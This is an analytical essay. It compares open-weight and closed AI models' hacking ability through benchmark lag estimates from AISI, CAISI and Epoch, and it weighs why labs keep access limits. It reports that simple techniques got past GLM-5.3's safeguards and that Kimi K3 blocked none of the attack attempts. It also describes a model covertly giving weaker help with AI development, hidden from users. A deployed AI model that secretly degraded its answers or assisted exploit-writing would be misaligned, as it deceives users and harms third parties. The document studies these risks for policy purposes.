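Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. The lag was 131 days, or a little over four months. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which had come out on 24 November 2025, 204 days (nearly seven months) earlier.

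AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. The two ends of this range come from different kinds of test, so it is not a margin of error.

A lag also shows only how long closed models stayed ahead at a level that open-weight models have now reached. Nobody can measure in advance how long today's best closed model will keep its lead, and past lags are a poor guide if closed models have just made a sudden jump.

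### The main estimates

AISI's 70 short tasks each test a single skill, and models get five attempts at each task. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

The longer test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

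AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April. It was five months behind closed models on the short tasks. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so its lag there was probably more than seven months. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months excludes the network result, which makes closed models' lead look smaller than it was. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

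CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from all its results, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests.

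By this method, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity and similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The release dates imply a lag of about four months in cybersecurity and six months overall.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index to compare the best open-weight and closed models since January. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

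The newest figures come from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who measured general ability on 3 December.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, citing October 2025 data | General | Best available | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months |
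| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. The lag for any single model is also imprecise, and averages over several models are more reliable. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. Closed models first passed the bottom of that range in August 2025, while the top is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three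 days after Kimi K2.6.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show. Public benchmarks may also overstate some models' abilities, because the questions or close copies of them can end up in training data. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Mythos Preview at 90% on the public SWE-bench Verified test. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which has models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. The unpublished test may just be harder. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, and CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

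Results also depend on *elicitation*, the work testers do to get the best performance from a model, such as improving its instructions or tools. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. An attacker with a particular target could spend much longer on elicitation than a testing institute assessing many models.

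All these estimates use release dates, so they leave out unreleased closed models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch's caveat that the true gap is probably larger for this reason. The release date is still the more useful starting point for judging an access limit, since outside defenders can't use an unreleased model either.

CAISI measured the closed models' abilities without their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't switch off. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Someone without trusted access may therefore get more help with an exploit from GLM-5.2 than from a closed model that is much better at writing exploits.

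### Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and its final stage is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

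| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% figure and GLM-5.2's zero. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model tested up to then, but its higher score came entirely from partial progress, and it never reached the stage that matters most to an attacker.

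It did better on the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten in May. An attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a high success rate. But the simulation has no defenders, and on a real network nine failed attempts might well set off an alarm.

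Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of these attempts. The Decoder suggests that the model's weakness at exploits may come from distillation, since Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of any answers that Moonshot copied from Claude. That is plausible, but Z.ai soon showed that a developer could close much of the gap through its own training.

### The test case of Mythos Preview

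If the lag is 6 to 7 months from 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between 7 October and 7 November. With AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, the earliest date would be 7 August.

Both calculations assume that Mythos Preview was an ordinary step forward, but it was an unusually large one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had followed the same trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up, until between March and June 2027. AISI likewise warned in July that it could not predict from its lag estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

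Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*). The two models share a base, so Z.ai achieved this gain in two months through additional training. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

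Those two scores come from different testers, and CAISI's setup seems slightly stricter, since it gave GLM-5.2 only 21.4%. KrASIA also notes that GLM-5.3 was weaker at the deeper stages of exploitation. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is therefore probably larger than three points.

Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were less cautious, writing on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

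Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports both the company's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and its warnings about open weights. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the result more carefully as a near match. In its own assessment on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The estimate by Lee and Barry doesn't settle the matter. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which seems to count back from October. That gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, and Mythos Preview appeared in the middle of that period. If the count started from GLM-5.3's release instead, GLM-5.3 would be no better than closed models from January or February. That is hard to reconcile with its exploit scores,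 because GLM-5.2 had already reached the February level.

By late August, about four and a half months after the restriction began, GLM-5.3 had probably almost matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Raschka's December figures measure general ability, so they can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has closed the remaining gap.

#### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began on 2 December 2026 and ends in June 2027.

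If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-class, the first such open-weight model arrived less than three months after the forecast, much sooner than Anthropic expected. Given GPT-6 Cyber's results, OpenAI very likely has a model of this class too. Anthropic's forecast referred to "many" companies, so two are too few to settle whether it was right. For defenders, the first model without effective safeguards matters more than the number of companies, because attackers need only one such model.

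### What the delay was worth

Apart from the interruption in June, the restriction gave selected defenders about 20 weeks with Mythos Preview and its successors before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The value of this head start depends on which ability the restriction withheld. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, and the case that Mythos Preview was a leap is much stronger for writing exploits.

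The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Among 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits probably paid for much more searching than before, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

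The delay therefore probably did little to keep attackers from finding flaws, but it gave defenders time to fix them before an unrestricted model made it easy to turn them into working attacks.

Some people doubt that even this mattered. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

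The calm in September is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview, and that head start may be one reason so little went wrong. The October disclosures don't prove that April would have gone badly, either, because disclosures report flaws rather than attacks, and defenders with good AI tools produce more of them.

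A delay also disadvantages defenders outside the programme. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, not just a few closed-model companies and their chosen partners. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes a similar case, citing his company's use of GLM-5.2 during the attack by OpenAI's agents. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

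Papadatos has the better argument about timing. An open-weight release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, but defenders still have to test fixes and install them on live systems. Z.ai's argument is stronger for organisations that would never have had access to Mythos, because a longer delay before release helps them only if someone else fixes the software they use.

### The cost of running a large open-weight model

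Anyone who downloads open weights still needs a computer that can run them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the base model behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at 700 billion parameters, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in a compressed form that uses one byte per parameter. In that form, the weights alone would take up 700 gigabytes at the higher parameter count, far more than a gaming computer can hold in memory.

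Most amateurs can't afford to buy such equipment, but they can afford to rent it. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to obtain working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published fixes for the flaws, so this figure excludes the cost of discovering a new one.

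A government or a criminal group that collects ransoms could easily afford these sums. The hardware requirement mostly limits people with little money or skill. Some users turn to hosting companies because of it, but an attacker can avoid most of a host's oversight by renting a bare server and installing the model there.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. If this also held for writing exploits, amateurs could run a model as good at it as Mythos Preview on a home computer by about April 2027. It could take longer, because the finding concerns general performance and Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead at writing exploits.

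## Why the limits stayed

Developers kept many limits even though restricting a model costs them sales and an open-weight model may match the restricted ability within months. They may have wanted to reduce danger, save computing power, avoid lawsuits or gain an advantage over competitors.

Companies' stated reasons for keeping the limits are weak evidence of their motives, because citing danger looks better in public than citing profit. Their actions are better evidence, since concern about danger and the desire for profit should lead to different kinds of limits.

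A limit imposed for safety should apply to every model with the dangerous ability, whatever the model's price. Customers shouldn't be able to pay to remove it, though they might get past it by proving who they are. A limit imposed to save computing power should fall on heavy users, whatever they are doing, and end once they pay the full cost or the company has enough chips.

A company that fears lawsuits would likely make its users responsible wherever it can, and be strictest about harm to people who never agreed to its terms. One protecting its market position would likely restrict the uses that help competitors most, and exempt itself from those restrictions.

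### Mythos became cheaper but stayed behind vetting

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Project Glasswing participants | $25/$125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Anyone | $10/$50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Project Glasswing participants | $10/$50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted applicants | $8/$40 |

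Computing cost may explain part of the original restriction. The Preview price, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* confirms, was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, quoted a leaked Anthropic draft that described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". A company short of chips might well offer such a model to only a few customers. But Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits, which would buy 4 trillion input tokens at the Preview price.

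By November, Anthropic had cut the price of Mythos by 68% and was selling Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, to everyone. An answer from Fable takes about as much computing power as one from Mythos, so a chip shortage would be a reason to limit both. It can't explain why the public can get marketing plans from Fable but not exploits. Anthropic may have cut its prices to compete, so the lower price doesn't necessarily mean the model became cheaper to run. But if Anthropic couldn't afford to serve the model, it probably wouldn't have lowered the price and opened it to the public.

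At the June prices, Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, which is further evidence that Anthropic did not restrict Mythos to charge more for it. Google was one of the first organisations to get the Preview, so the restriction does not look like an attempt to keep the model from competitors either.

The best evidence that the limits stayed for safety reasons is that Anthropic also restricts a cheaper model. Opus 5.5's input price is half that of Mythos 5.2, but security teams have to apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of both. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, which puts it between Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) and Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). The limit therefore depends on what a model can do rather than on whether Anthropic sells it as a premium product.

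Anthropic has also gained publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. The publicity may have made the decision to restrict the model easier, but a few weeks of restriction would have been enough to get it, and Anthropic has required vetting for access to the cyber abilities for about eight months.

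LLM Stats, a site that compares AI models, says Anthropic's own safety policy didn't require it to restrict Mythos in April. Since the recall in June, Anthropic has also had reason to fear another government order, but it restricted Mythos two months before the first one.

### Limits that disappear for a higher price

In April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions, but people could still use it with Claude if they paid by the token. OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default either way, so paying by the token did not make an agent safer. Computing cost explains the change much better than safety does, because customers who pay by the token bear the expense of a busy agent. Even large companies can underestimate that expense. Axios reported that ServiceNow and Uber were among the businesses that had already spent their AI token budgets for the whole year.

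Fable 5 had both kinds of limit from launch. Customers who paid by the token could use it without waiting. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, they would need to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in their plans again. Those credits would get a subscriber past the capacity limit, but even a biologist who paid full price for every token had most biology questions diverted to Opus 4.8.

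Limits caused by a shortage of computing power should loosen as the shortage eases, and Anthropic has raised several of its usage caps since May. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company has underestimated its computing needs before and has now committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment. If it has overestimated its needs this time, it will have expensive machines sitting idle and a strong reason to loosen the caps further.

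### Fable 5's limits on AI development

The motive for limiting help with building AI is harder to identify. Fable 5's system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, runs to 319 pages. One paragraph disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with developing frontier language models. Interconnects quotes examples such as building the data and software systems for a model's main training, spreading that training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

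Users were told when Fable's other safeguards took effect, but not when this one did. Fable still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful through methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose training code performed badly could not have known whether the safeguard had weakened Fable's answer.

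Criticism began within hours of the launch on 9 June. The next day Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that API users would be given a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner. The explanation is believable partly because it is unflattering, since it means Anthropic put a quick launch ahead of telling customers what they were getting.

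The safety argument for the limit itself is that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems faster and with weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a further argument, based on national security, that Claude shouldn't help foreign adversaries get more out of their own AI chips.

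The competitive case starts with Anthropic's rivalry with these other developers. Its terms already barred them from using Claude to build competing models. Interconnects saw the hidden safeguard as a way to entrench Anthropic's lead. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed instead that the leading lab be barred from using its top model for this work while others could use it.

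Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake here. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share-offering documents that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Fable's limit therefore covers the use that Anthropic considers decisive for its own success.

Anthropic's exemption for itself is consistent with the safety case, since the stated worry was about developers with weaker safeguards. But a limit based on that worry should depend on a developer's safeguards. This one depends on the subject of the request, so a careful university lab gets the same treatment as a reckless company. Anthropic runs programmes that exempt vetted security teams and life scientists from other limits, yet its page on Mythos 5.2 mentions none for AI researchers. Anthropic would find it difficult to judge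 another lab's safety practices and has little commercial reason to try.

The small share of affected traffic isn't evidence for either motive, because few people build frontier models and a narrow limit would suit both. Anthropic probably had both motives, and the competitive one is much more plausible here than for Mythos's cyber abilities. After the criticism, Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the limit. Willison would have preferred it to drop the limit entirely.

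The episode also damaged trust in Anthropic's better-supported limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

### Fear of lawsuits

ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, reads Claude's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences of the agent's actions. Such a clause may help Anthropic in a dispute with a customer, but it offers much less protection if an agent breaks into a server owned by someone who never accepted the terms.

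Anthropic isn't confident that its contracts would protect it even against customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes a version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents. The company also considered it unsettled whether an agent's action can legally bind the person who deployed the agent.

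Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, suggested that month that responsibility would fall on developers or the users who instruct agents. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

The public version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists the kinds of claim that Anthropic expects it could face, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. The outcome of such claims may depend heavily on whether courts treat an AI system as a product or a service. The FTC had also sent Anthropic a compulsory demand that month for information on subjects including privacy and product safety.

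Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's insurance also didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). That case had nothing to do with agents, but it shows that even a lawsuit that doesn't involve a catastrophe can exceed the company's cover.

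These warnings show what Anthropic could be sued for, but they are poor evidence of why it kept any particular limit. Companies selling shares have to disclose their risks, and a long list makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned.

Fear of lawsuits also doesn't easily explain several of the companies' decisions. A cautious lawyer would like permission prompts, because every click is a record that the user approved the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with a classifier, so its own system now approves many of the commands that cause damage. It also let Claude in Chrome open financial sites. OpenAI moved its browser agent to its own servers, which may give it a weaker defence than Perplexity had against Amazon.

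Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A company whose main concern was liability would avoid these. Anthropic presumably gave them to win or keep business.

Liability better explains the limits on agents that spend money, because a user who has confirmed a payment can't easily blame the developer for it. But asking for confirmation also protects the user from mistakes, so a company that cared only about safety might well have required it too.

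### Closed models and the labs' own products

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models that only they and their partners can run. If they published the weights, any hosting company could sell the same model. Axios argued during July's dispute over open weights that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Revenue is a better guide to what companies do than to what they sign, since Google and OpenAI backed the industry's letter but kept their best models closed.

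Older models help separate the commercial motive from safety. Once open-weight models have overtaken an old version of Claude, publishing its weights would give attackers little they don't already have. Anthropic still doesn't publish them. Safety could be part of the reason, since old weights might help people find jailbreaks that work on newer models. But publishing them would also create competition for Anthropic's cheaper products and reveal something about its methods to rivals, and those are probably the stronger reasons.

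A lab could go further and refuse to sell its best model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this could suit a lab with a narrow lead, since it could build products that competitors can't match with older models. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea and said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

So far the labs have mostly behaved as Altman promised. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, though Interconnects estimated that it had finished training the model more than two months earlier. Testing and building safeguards could explain the delay. Keeping the model private would have cost Anthropic revenue just before its share offering. The company reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*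 (2026).

There are partial examples, though. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, runs on the restricted model Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic can sell some of the model's work without selling direct access to it. The limit on AI development reserves one valuable use of Fable for Anthropic's own staff.

The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit a commercial explanation. Anthropic lost its military business because it would not drop its last two prohibitions. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the conflict could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The refusal may have won Anthropic some admirers, but the company could hardly have counted on them to make up for the loss.

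### How the motives overlap

Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned investors that similar pauses could let rivals pull ahead. The delay was one of the company's most expensive precautions, which suggests that it took theft very seriously. But stolen weights would be useful to both criminals and competitors, and the delay doesn't show which worried the company more.

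Safety also helps Anthropic sell its products, because the company uses its reputation for being careful to court business customers. A classifier that stops an attack may also prevent a lawsuit and reassure a bank. Such a limit often has no single motive, because people in the company may support it for different reasons.

A limit can also reduce risk whatever its motive, though the motive matters more for how long the limit will last. If Anthropic kept Claude's weights closed only to make money, it could still ban a criminal's account or withdraw a model within hours.

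| Limit | Motive that fits best | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Product strategy, with safety for the newest models | Selling access stops being profitable |
| Vetting for Mythos's cyber abilities | Safety | Better ways to tell defenders from attackers, or an equally capable open-weight model |
| Fable's limit on AI development | Product strategy and safety | Competitors offer the same help |
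| Usage caps on subscriptions | Computing cost, with some product strategy | More chips or cheaper models |
| Confirmation before payments | Safety and liability | Agents that rarely make mistakes, or users who find the questions annoying |
| Revenue thresholds in open-weight licences | Product strategy | The developer finds a better way to earn money from the model |

The table omits isolated government networks because they exist mainly to protect the customer's secrets, which is not one of the four motives.

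Commercial reasons for withholding weights can change quickly. Meta, for example, went only about six months without publishing its flagship's weights. Axios expects that if open models win, AI will become more of a commodity and Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits will come under pressure. A lab that no longer earned much from selling access might then publish its weights to attract customers to something else. The model would be as dangerous as before, but the lab could no longer ban accounts or recall it.

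Companies may also relax safety limits that become too expensive. Mills points out that Anthropic's success depends on having the best models, and that the company admits its models may improve faster than its safety measures. Shareholders will probably make this tension worse. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic isn't willing to slow frontier development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

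According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. The warning will make it harder for shareholders to object to such a decision, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to make one.
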